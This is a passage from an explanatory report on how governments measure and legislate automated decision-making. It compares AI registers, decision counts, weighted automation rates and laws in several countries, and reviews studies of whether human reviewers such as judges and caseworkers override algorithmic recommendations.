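Filling in an entry can still be useful inside government. The Dutch study found that it made civil servants think about whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing the risks. But oversight bodies and campaigners found the published information of limited use, and only 5 per cent of entries included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Like the published decision code discussed earlier, a register meets only part of Bovens's first condition for accountability.

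Some governments publish written statements instead of lists. Since February 2025, Australian federal agencies have had to publish statements about how they use AI. *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, reports that many of these were hard to find or not very informative.

### What the American growth figures measure

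The American inventory has the longest run of recent figures, so readers are most likely to see a trend in it. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by the congressional auditor GAO, covers 11 agencies. Their reported AI use cases rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and those involving generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose from 32 to 282.

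Published figures for the inventory's growth from 2024 to 2025 differ. Global Government Forum reports that the total rose by 105 per cent, from 1,757 to 3,611, with 56 agencies covered. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 41 agencies and an increase of 69 per cent. Both report about 3,600 use cases for 2025, so the difference must come from the 2024 total, which Brookings' percentage implies was around 2,130. Any growth rate quoted from this inventory therefore depends on which 2024 list it starts from.

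NASA alone appears to account for more than a fifth of the federal increase. It reported 425 use cases, about 2,260 per cent more than the year before, according to FedScoop, which implies an earlier count of about 18. The Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the overall growth probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also from NASA.

Brookings also notes that some offices are unsure what to report and that some use cases lack a stable identifier that would let researchers follow them from year to year. It adds that the inventories omit AI used in federal agencies by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. This gap is important for studying democratic control because the team's work came from the centre of government and aimed to change how agencies operated.

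The high-impact category seems more promising because it is meant to cover systems with serious consequences for people. In 2025 it contained 445 use cases, or 12.3 per cent of the total. The equivalent category in 2024 contained 351, or 16.5 per cent, but was defined differently. The Biden administration's category covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes, whereas the Trump administration's covers AI that is "the principal basis" for them.

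Under the newer wording, an agency could argue that a model which only makes recommendations falls outside the category because caseworkers also consider other things. The invented agency's 30,000 signed claims could then drop out of the high-impact count even if staff handled them exactly as before. Among the use cases Brookings could match across the two years, 32 lost their high-impact label, including nine for law enforcement at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Still, about 85 per cent of the matched high-impact cases kept the label.

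Agencies also left many of the most relevant questions unanswered. For over 85 per cent of the high-impact systems in use, they omitted some of the required information about how they were managing the risks.

### Sweden's count of decisions

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) surveyed government agencies about decisions concerning private individuals and companies. The 13 agencies that responded made 148 million such decisions in 2019. Of these, 137 million went through automated decision-making processes, and 121 million were fully automated. The agencies had 112 automated processes in total.

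Computers alone made 82 per cent of the decisions in the survey. Another 16 million, or 11 per cent, went through an automated process but were not fully automated. The remaining 11 million, about 7 per cent, did not go through one. Counting every decision that went through an automated process would give a rate of 93 per cent.

These are among the most useful numbers in the field because they count decisions about people and companies. But they cover only the Swedish agencies that answered. They also combine very different kinds of decisions, so the 82 per cent is not strictly an automation rate, and it mostly reflects a few big agencies. The Social Insurance Agency, the Tax Agency and the Transport Agency accounted for 80 per cent of the automated decisions, through 46 of the 112 processes.

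The auditors examined one process at each of those three agencies: parental benefit, the annual income tax of private individuals, and learner's permits for new drivers. Like the Dutch tax returns described earlier, all three involve large numbers of cases and fairly detailed rules, which are applied to facts that other records can often confirm. Computers may not decide a similar share of cases in areas such as child protection in either country.

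Swedish public administration has used automated decisions since the 1970s, and the count predates the current generation of AI systems, so the figures don't support the idea that machines took over only recently. The count covers a single year and cannot show whether the automated share was rising. Sweden would need to repeat the survey with the same agencies and the same definition of a decision to find out.

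An auditor interested in efficiency can see a higher automation rate as an improvement, and these auditors mostly approved of what they saw. People got decisions faster, and the same automatic checks applied to everyone. Administrative costs had fallen in all three processes, though the auditors could attribute the fall to automation only for parental benefit. They also recommended that the Transport Agency consider automating more of its work on learner's permits.

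The auditors were concerned that the three agencies tested whether their IT systems worked properly but did little to check afterwards whether fully automated decisions were correct. The agencies' manual checks on cases with a high risk of fraud or error were also inadequate. In some cases they had no clear and readable record of an automated decision. The auditors also found shortcomings in how agencies divided responsibility for the automated processes, and told the Tax Agency to clarify who was responsible for its automated decisions.

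Those findings are much more relevant to accountability than the 82 per cent figure. An official cannot explain a decision to a parliamentary committee without a readable record of how the computer reached it, and the committee does not know whom to call if responsibility is unclear. The auditors found these problems by examining how the agencies worked, and could not have found them from the totals alone.

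### Why the two counts diverge

A register lists each process once, however many decisions it makes. Sweden's 112 processes produced an average of about 1.1 million fully automated decisions each. If the three largest agencies' 80 per cent share refers to fully automated decisions, their processes averaged about 2.1 million each, compared with fewer than 400,000 for the other processes.

*Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the Data in government blog, describes a tool in the British register that automatically issues energy bill rebates under the Warm Home Discount Scheme. People receive the money without applying, which helps those who might never have heard of the scheme. In a count of systems, this tool counts the same as a chatbot that directs visitors to the right page of a website.

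A count of automated systems can differ widely from a count of decisions about people, as the American inventory shows. The Social Security Administration, which decides whether people get retirement and disability benefits, listed about 33 use cases, while NASA, which mostly explores space, listed 425. The figure of 33 is inferred from Brookings, which reports that 17 of the Social Security Administration's use cases, or 52 per cent, support service delivery and benefits processing.

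The other cause of the divergence is the definition of AI. Many automated decisions come from programs that follow fixed rules, such as "refuse if income is above the limit". The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output from the data it receives. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission treated some rule-based expert systems as AI, but not simple statistical methods such as linear regression. It also conceded that no exhaustive list was possible. Peljto and colleagues explain that a definition that excludes rule-based software would leave some scoring and eligibility systems out of the EU database, and out of any national register that copied the definition.

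Suppose that at the invented benefits agency, ordinary rule-based software decides the 60,000 fully automated claims, and a machine-learning model recommends outcomes for the 30,000 that caseworkers sign. An AI inventory would list only the model, so it would cover the claims that a person at least signs and omit the ones that nobody looks at.

The AI inventory and the automation rate can also change differently over time. If the agency replaced its old rule-based software with an AI system that decided the same 60,000 claims, the inventory would gain an entry but the automation rate would stay at 60 per cent. If it extended the old software to another 20,000 claims, the rate would rise to 80 per cent and the inventory would not change. The first change would matter more to someone worried about whether anyone can explain the system, and the second to someone worried about whether a person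 sees each case.

Parliament can learn more from a count of decisions about how much casework people still do, and more from a register about which systems exist and who runs them, which a committee must know before it can question anyone. A design choice such as the agency's formula for irregular earnings adds nothing to a count of individual decisions and may not appear in the register.

### Giving some decisions more weight

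An automation rate treats a decision about a €50 supplement as equal to one that determines whether a family can pay its rent. A *weighted* rate gives some decisions more influence than others. To weight by money, an analyst adds up the sums at stake in the fully automated decisions and divides by the sums at stake in all decisions:

*money-weighted rate = money at stake in fully automated decisions ÷ money at stake in all decisions*

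Suppose the claims that the invented agency automates are worth €1,000 each on average, because the software handles the simple ones. Claims for which the software only recommends an outcome average €3,000, and claims that caseworkers decide alone average €5,000. The automated claims then make up 60 per cent of all claims but only 30 per cent of their total value (€60 million out of €200 million).

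The automated share can be different again when only refusals are counted. Suppose the software refuses 2,000 claims, all from people who plainly do not qualify, while caseworkers refuse 12,000 after a recommendation and 6,000 on their own. The software alone then makes 10 per cent of the refusals.

The agency then changes one rule. When a simple claim is missing a document, the software now refuses the claim instead of asking for the document. This adds 16,000 automatic refusals, all among the 60,000 claims that the software was already deciding.

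| Invented agency | Fully automated | Signed recommendation | Caseworker alone | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 | 60% |
| Money at stake | €60m | €90m | €50m | 30% |
| Refusals before the rule change | 2,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 10% |
| Refusals after the rule change | 18,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 50% |

The ordinary automation rate stays at 60 per cent and the share of money at 30 per cent, but the software's share of refusals has risen fivefold, and 16,000 more people have a reason to complain. A committee that received only the ordinary rate would not know about these changes.

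Each weighting has a bias. Weighting by money makes large claims count for more, though a small payment can matter more to a poor household than a large one does to a company. Counting refusals focuses on the people most likely to want an explanation, but leaves out mistaken payments, which an agency may later demand back. A sensible agency would publish the plain rate alongside both weighted ones, separately for each benefit. It should already have the information, because it has to record the outcome and the amount to pay anyone.

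None of this helps if the agency can choose what counts as a decision. Suppose it also makes 300,000 automatic adjustments a year to payments when claimants' earnings change. If it counts each one as a decision, 360,000 out of 400,000 decisions are fully automated and the rate rises from 60 to 90 per cent, although caseworkers are doing the same work as before. There may be good arguments for including the adjustments, since a wrong one can leave someone short of money. But a comparison between two years or two countries is useful only if both treat the adjustments the same way.

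The problem gets worse when a government makes the automation share a target. If a minister promised to automate 90 per cent of decisions, the agency could meet the target by changing its definition of an automated decision. A promise to automate half of all services would be even vaguer. If the agency offered ten services and one accounted for most claims, automating that one would automate most claims but only a tenth of the services. To meet the target, managers might then automate four more small services with difficult cases, where the savings were low and the mistakes more serious.

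An agency that wanted to look cautious could instead reduce its recorded automation rate to zero by having someone click "confirm" on each of the 60,000 automated claims, even if nobody opened a file. Whether the law would still treat those claims as automated depends on how the statute defines human involvement.

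## Laws that say when a computer may decide

Legislatures differ on what counts as an automated decision. If an official clicks "confirm" on a claim without opening the file, the decision may count as human in one country and automated in another. Their statutes are useful evidence because they publicly record how much decision-making power lawmakers have agreed to hand over to computers.

Researchers can turn such texts into data by *coding* them, which means answering the same questions about every law from a fixed list of options. For automated decisions, the main questions are which decisions a computer may make alone, who authorises this, whether it may handle decisions that call for discretion, and whether a person must be able to intervene. The simplest coding counts permissions. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*,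 cite an Australian government count of 46 provisions, as of 2024, that let a computer make decisions under a statute. They add that parliament introduced these provisions ad hoc, many without any safeguards, which the count doesn't show.

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will usually need the legal authorisation, because a claimant who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent. Article 22 therefore requires legislation for most public decisions of this kind. The regulation's preamble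 weakens this requirement by allowing laws that no parliament has voted on, if the country's constitution permits them.

The word "solely" seems to make the law easy to avoid by having somebody sign the decision. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines from 2018. They advised that human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

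The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a private German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept secret how much each factor counted. It argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision.

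The judges disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that applicants would otherwise have a gap in their protection, because the lender would have to explain a decision whose basis it didn't know, while SCHUFA, which did know, would not have to explain it.

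After this ruling, a system's legal status can depend on how people use it. If caseworkers at the invented benefits agency nearly always sign what the model recommends, a court might treat those 30,000 recommendations as automated decisions. The legally automated share of the agency's decisions would then rise from 60 to 90 per cent, with no change in how its staff work. But the Court gave no percentage for "draws strongly", and its case involved two separate organisations. The agency runs its own model and can explain it to claimants, so the gap that troubled the judges is smaller there.

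### What counts as meaningful involvement

Britain kept the EU regulation after Brexit, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A minister can also make regulations specifying whether particular arrangements count as meaningful human involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve.

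Approving the computer's decision without opening the file would very probably fail this test. It is much harder to predict how a court would judge a caseworker who spends two minutes on each file and always agrees with the computer.

The Act also changed the default rule for solely automated decisions with significant effects. EU law prohibits them unless an exception applies, whereas British law now allows them unless they rely on sensitive data such as health records, for which tighter conditions remain. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the people affected and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A council that wanted to automate parking permits would still need a lawful basis for using residents' data, but it would not need a law authorising the automation.

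Canada requires more human involvement when a system could do more harm. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers tools that assist an official as well as those that replace one. Before using such a tool, a federal department completes a questionnaire that produces an impact score. Level I covers scores up to 25 per cent of the maximum, level II up to 50 per cent, level III up to 75 per cent, and level IV anything higher. Systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement, but at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.

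A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for safeguards can take 15 per cent off its impact score. Suppose a system's raw score is 58 per cent of the maximum, which is level III. With the reduction, the score is:

*58 × 0.85 = 49.3 per cent*

The system drops to level II, so the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. This may be sensible if the safeguards work, but the department itself answers the questions about them. The directive comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, which can change it without a vote in parliament. It is therefore good evidence of the limits the executive has set for itself, but not of what the legislature has agreed to.

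### Laws that rule out discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, sets two conditions for fully automating an administrative act (a binding ruling on an individual case). First, a legal provision, which can be a statute or an executive regulation, must permit it. Second, the authority must have no discretion about what to do and no latitude in judging whether a vague legal term applies. Charging a fixed permit fee could therefore qualify, unlike granting a waiver for "hardship".

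Germany has separate rules for taxes and social benefits. A tax office may assess a return automatically unless there is a reason for an official to look at it. Taxpayers can supply that reason by writing in a field for further information, which is a simpler way to get human review than most other laws offer.

Lawmakers can get around the ban on automating discretion by replacing "hardship" with "income below €1,000 a month", which removes the discretion. The 1986 Dutch law on student grants did much the same. A coder would not find this loophole in section 35a.

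Nordic countries differ considerably in which decisions they let authorities automate. Since 2018, Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act has listed automated decisions among the ways an authority can decide, and it does not exclude discretionary decisions. A researcher coding the law would record one general permission, no matter how many decisions agencies automated under it. Norway's welfare administration may not automate decisions that rest on discretionary criteria unless the outcome is beyond doubt.

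Finland legislated on automated decisions after its authorities had begun making them. In 2019 its Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman found that the tax administration's automated decisions lacked an adequate legal basis. Under rules in force since May 2023, an authority may automate a decision if the case needs no individual consideration or if an official has already handled the part that does. People must write the processing rules in advance, which leaves little room for software that learns its own rules. Anyone who disagrees with the outcome must normally be able to ask the authority to correct it, free of charge.

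### Australia's "evaluative determinations"

Australia has recently taken the opposite approach to Germany. Its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. In May 2026 the government introduced a bill mainly to slow the growth in the scheme's costs and fight fraud, but it also let computers make decisions. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August and it became law the next day, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament*. The department's summary of the last Senate amendments, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists none on automation.

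Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) sets out how the government thinks the automation should work. The chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme may arrange in writing for a computer program to make all or part of a decision under certain provisions. These decisions can include "evaluative determinations", which means exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. For each evaluative determination, the chief executive must first publish an instrument that specifies circumstances and the outcome that always follows from them. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect, and any case outside them goes to a person.

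For example, a program might approve a claim for equipment if the item is on an approved list, costs less than a set amount and fits the participant's plan. The government also cites the volume of claims, since the agency processes more than 660,000 a day and could not handle them all manually.

Part of the disagreement comes from how broad the legal category is. The chief executive must be "satisfied" that a claim arrived on time. In law that is a state of mind, but a computer can check the timing by comparing two dates. The government maintains that people will still decide truly discretionary matters. Brennan and her colleagues at the Human Technology Institute in Sydney give a different kind of example, a benefit for citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty. A database can confirm citizenship, but someone has to judge the risk. UTS (2026), the university that houses the institute,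 adds that such decisions have no single right answer.

Under the instrument, the chief executive still exercises the discretion, but only once, for every future case that fits the description, much as the Dutch system designers did when they put a statute into code. The Australian version is at least public, because an amendment described in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) requires the agency to publish details no later than seven days before certain automated arrangements start. But members of parliament cannot veto the instrument, and Brennan and colleagues argue that only primary legislation should set limits on automating judgement. To their knowledge, no earlier Australian law had expressly authorised automated discretion.

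The critics object even more strongly to the minister's power to extend the law. Parliament listed four sections of the NDIS Act, mainly about claims and payments, though one covers what goes into participants' existing plans. The minister can add any other section and, if it involves evaluative determinations, need only be satisfied that adding it is "appropriate". In theory, the critics say, a minister could automate the whole scheme. The government replies that it listed only provisions for which it already knew how automation would work from start to finish, and that parliament can scrutinise each addition. It has not yet decided, for example, how far computers should be involved in a new system for planning people's support. Brennan and colleagues argue that, given this uncertainty, parliament should wait until the government can show that a system works.

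The two sides also disagree about correcting mistakes. The chief executive can replace a computer's decision that is "not correct or preferable", but cannot delegate this power to staff. Brennan and colleagues expect a bottleneck and note that the chief executive does not have to consider a request. Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, overstates the bill's effect in saying that it removes the right of appeal. According to the memorandum, the law treats a computer's decision as the chief executive's own, so existing rights to have a tribunal or court review it still apply. The institute has a narrower concern that is harder to dismiss, which is that planned rules will make the assessment of a person's needs an "input" that a tribunal cannot change directly.

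### Coding two of the laws

The sheet below is an illustration, not an established instrument. It applies the four questions to the German section and the Australian law.

| Question | Possible codes | Germany, section 35a | Australia, NDIS law of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions may a computer make alone? | Named list; open class; all | Open class: any act that another provision allows | Named list of four sections, which the minister can extend |
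| Who authorises it? | Parliament; executive; either; nobody | Either | Parliament for the four, the minister for the rest |
| May a computer handle discretion? | No; within fixed rules; yes | No | Within fixed rules |
| Must a person be able to intervene? | Before the decision; afterwards on request; if an official chooses; no rule | No rule in this section | If the chief executive chooses |

On the last question, Germany looks misleadingly lax compared with Australia because the comparison leaves out the suitable safeguards that EU law separately requires. Australians, too, can often appeal under provisions that the new law does not change. A coder therefore has to decide whether to read one section or everything that applies to the decision. Reading everything is better, but it takes far longer and requires someone who knows each legal system.

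Coders can also disagree about the same words. On discretion, one lawyer might code the Australian law "yes", because parliament used the word, and another "within fixed rules". Researchers usually check for this by having two people code the same texts independently. Suppose two lawyers sort 40 provisions by whether they allow automated discretion, and agree on 34, or 85 per cent. If each answers "no" for 32 of the 40, they would agree on 68 per cent by chance alone. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for that:

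*kappa = (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.53*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This question's kappa is 0.53, so the lawyers should probably rewrite it before anyone uses it to compare countries.

### Use without permission, and permission without use

Statutes are a poor guide to what agencies do. Finland's tax office automated decisions before it had proper authority. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, in a report subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't", that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled income support under a partly automated system.

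The Australian government considers that a program which only helps an official, for instance by recommending an outcome, does not generally need statutory authority. Coding the new law would therefore miss most decision support. A separate duty under Australia's Privacy Act, which starts on 10 December 2026, will cover some of it. Barrett's *AI in the NDIS* explains that organisations will have to disclose in their privacy policies when programs make significant decisions about people or "substantially assist" in making them.

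An agency may never use its legal permission to automate, so counting every permission as a handover of power would be the opposite error. The NDIS chief executive, for example, may automate decisions under the four sections but does not have to. In this case an analyst can check which provisions are affected, because the agency must publish a statement naming those for which it has arranged automation. Its annual report must also describe the kinds of computer decisions that turned out to be wrong. But the agency does not have to report how many were wrong or how many decisions were automated, so parliament may not learn the error rate or the automation rate from the report.

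### Why permission can be a form of control

A parliament that knowingly lets a computer apply its rules is using its authority much as it does when it lets a minister or caseworker apply them. It could have refused, and it can repeal the permission later. A rise in the number of permissions may even mean that democratic control is growing. When Finland passed its law, for example, elected representatives set conditions for a practice that officials had begun without them.

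How much democratic control a vote represents depends on what the representatives knew and how specific the permission was. The four sections in the Australian law are fairly strong evidence of control, because members could read the list and object to it. The minister's later additions are weaker evidence, because either house can strike one down, but it stands without a vote if nobody moves to do so. Sweden's general permission is weaker still as evidence about any particular system, since members approved it without knowing which decisions agencies would automate years later.

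Parliament scrutinised the Australian bill at length, but this had little visible effect on the committee's advice. The Medical Republic's *NDIS amendments “too far, too fast”* reports that a Senate inquiry received almost 5,000 submissions, most of them against the bill in its current form, and made a single recommendation, to pass it. Weisenberger counts 28 senators in favour, 12 against and 36 not voting. The low turnout doesn't prove indifference, because parties in the Senate commonly balance each other's absences. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Senate had backed a bill to let human assessors override an aged-care tool, so its members were aware of the issue.

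The government has asked the Attorney-General to develop a common framework for automated decisions across federal agencies, which might replace the ad hoc permissions. The NDIS law requires an independent review. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing dates this review to 2029, but the memorandum ties it to another review due to begin in October 2027. The topics the reviewers must examine include access to the scheme, outcomes for participants and rights of appeal, but not automation. Parliament may therefore have to ask separately for evidence on automation before it decides whether to keep the permission.

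## Studies of whether human reviewers change the outcome

A statute can require an official to take part in a decision, but this has little effect if the official approves whatever the computer proposes. Researchers have therefore studied what people do when a system gives them bad advice. The results vary widely, though trained staff working on familiar cases have generally done better than members of the public in online experiments.

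### Experiments with bad advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output and discount information that contradicts it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how it can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong recommendation, such as a proposal to refuse a valid claim, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. People can also show the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, and ignore useful advice after seeing the system get something wrong.

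*Selective adherence* means following advice when it matches a stereotype or an existing belief, and ignoring it otherwise. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested for automation bias and selective adherence in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

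In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. A second experiment, with 904, found the same, but its participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, civil servants might do worse when there has been no recent scandal.

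These experiments measure automation bias by comparing trust in a machine with trust in a person. Someone who accepts bad advice equally from both shows no automation bias by this measure, but would still be a poor reviewer.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, researchers gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers tended to follow recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Such officers may well reject a faulty recommendation, but they are also likely to reject a correct one that challenges a prejudice.

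The results depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The other four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and when similar studies did find a bias, it was much weaker. A government that wants to know whether its caseworkers show this bias should therefore test them directly.

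*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent probability of following it (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

Experts still make these mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25 per cent, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times (about 7 per cent) and from a wrong answer to a right one 29 times. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The 7 per cent cannot be compared with the cadets' 8.3 per cent because it is a share of all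 assessments, including those in which the AI was right.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. There seems to be little comparable evidence on officials who review text written by language models. Checking a drafted letter or summary may well be harder than checking a score, because the reviewer has to notice what the draft leaves out.

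### Judges and risk scores

Real cases have consequences that an experiment can't reproduce. American courts are a useful source of such cases because many judges see a risk score but can depart from it.

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* describes the version used from March 2011 to July 2013, which rated defendants with 0 to 5 points low risk, those with 6 to 13 moderate and those with 14 to 24 high. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The scoring method stayed the same, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the scores.

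Albright compared how decisions changed for defendants who now had a lenient recommendation and for those who did not. Lenient decisions rose by about 50 per cent among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of the increase might have come from judges who had previously ignored the scores, because the new policy also required them to consider risk. Albright estimates that judges had already used the scores in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjusting for the cases in which they had not, she finds that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

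She suggests that a recommendation protects the judge, because if a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. Following the advice for this reason is not automation bias, since the judge may understand the case well and prefer the choice that is easier to defend. But the people who set the threshold at 14 points have still gained influence over the outcome, even though the judge's formal powers are unchanged.

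Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory, but judges did not have to follow the recommendations. The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change. Yet according to research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, risk tools used before trial reduced incarceration much less than reformers had hoped, or not at all, mostly because judges differed so much in how far they complied. In Kentucky, judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, so their discretion widened the racial gap.

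Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reviewed reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and stress that the effects of risk assessment tools depend on how judges use them. Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), by the same researchers, compares offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to prison. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Judges followed fewer than half of all such recommendations.

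Much of the judges' disagreement with the recommendations seems to have been deliberate. Young offenders had high scores because age is a strong predictor of crime, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Use of the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. In the researchers' simulations, the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. The researchers found no robust fall in reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In the version published in 2024, they conclude that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young.

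Whether the Virginia judges were right to override the score depends on what sentencing is for. Many of their overrides were mistakes if the only goal is to predict reoffending, but if the law also values giving teenagers a second chance, the judges were serving a goal that the score could not. An analyst who calls an override wrong therefore needs to say which goal it fails to serve.

### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

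In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a computer fault gave child-protection workers wrong scores in live cases, which nobody would do deliberately. The county was unusually open about the fault.

Since August 2016, staff on the county's child-maltreatment hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a call. If the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the software calculated some scores from incorrect data. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, spanning the tool's introduction.

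Workers took the tool into account but did not always follow it. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it arrived, but their choices matched its scores more closely afterwards. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls marked on the screen for mandatory investigation, but only 57 per cent of those marked by mistake.

That nine-point difference is modest, and the 57 per cent is not a failure rate, because what the caller said could justify a visit even if the call was marked by mistake, as when the screen showed 18 and the true score was 17. The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the rest. The county offered services to the family after more than half of the investigations of underestimated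 calls, compared with 15 per cent for other calls in the same range.

It helped that the workers heard the allegation itself, could look up the original records and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Most displayed scores were also close to the correct ones. The "correct" score was only the one the model should have produced. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's human services department explains that it later dropped one of the model's two predictions, whether someone would report the child again, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Some of the workers' departures from the correct score may therefore have been good decisions too.

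*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that newer workers followed the tool's scores more closely than did senior staff who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. An agency could therefore lose its ability to catch the tool's errors through ordinary staff turnover, without changing its software or rules.

In *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed what caseworkers said about the scores in transcripts of their discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they often said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the family's history. The transcripts alone can't show whether this was a sound objection or a convenient excuse.

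Two randomised trials suggest that a score can improve decisions even when people remain free to ignore it. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills gave workers support from an algorithm in some of 4,681 cases and found a 29 per cent reduction in hospital admissions for child injuries. The first version of the paper (2025) also reports that these workers scrutinised complementary information better. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Both trials are evidence that people can use a score and still think for themselves, though neither shows how many wrong scores the staff would have caught.

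### When clerks rarely change anything

The Polish government gave its clerks much less discretion. Between 2014 and 2019, job centres used a computer-based interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Each piece of data earned between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on rights in the information society. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that 2 per cent of unemployed people were placed in profile I, 65 per cent in II and 33 per cent in III.

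Clerks could in principle change a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. HIIG notes that the rules made a profile difficult to change, so clerks could have left a profile alone even when they thought it was wrong. The low rate is therefore not strong evidence of automation bias. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal, so an error the clerk did not correct was likely to remain.

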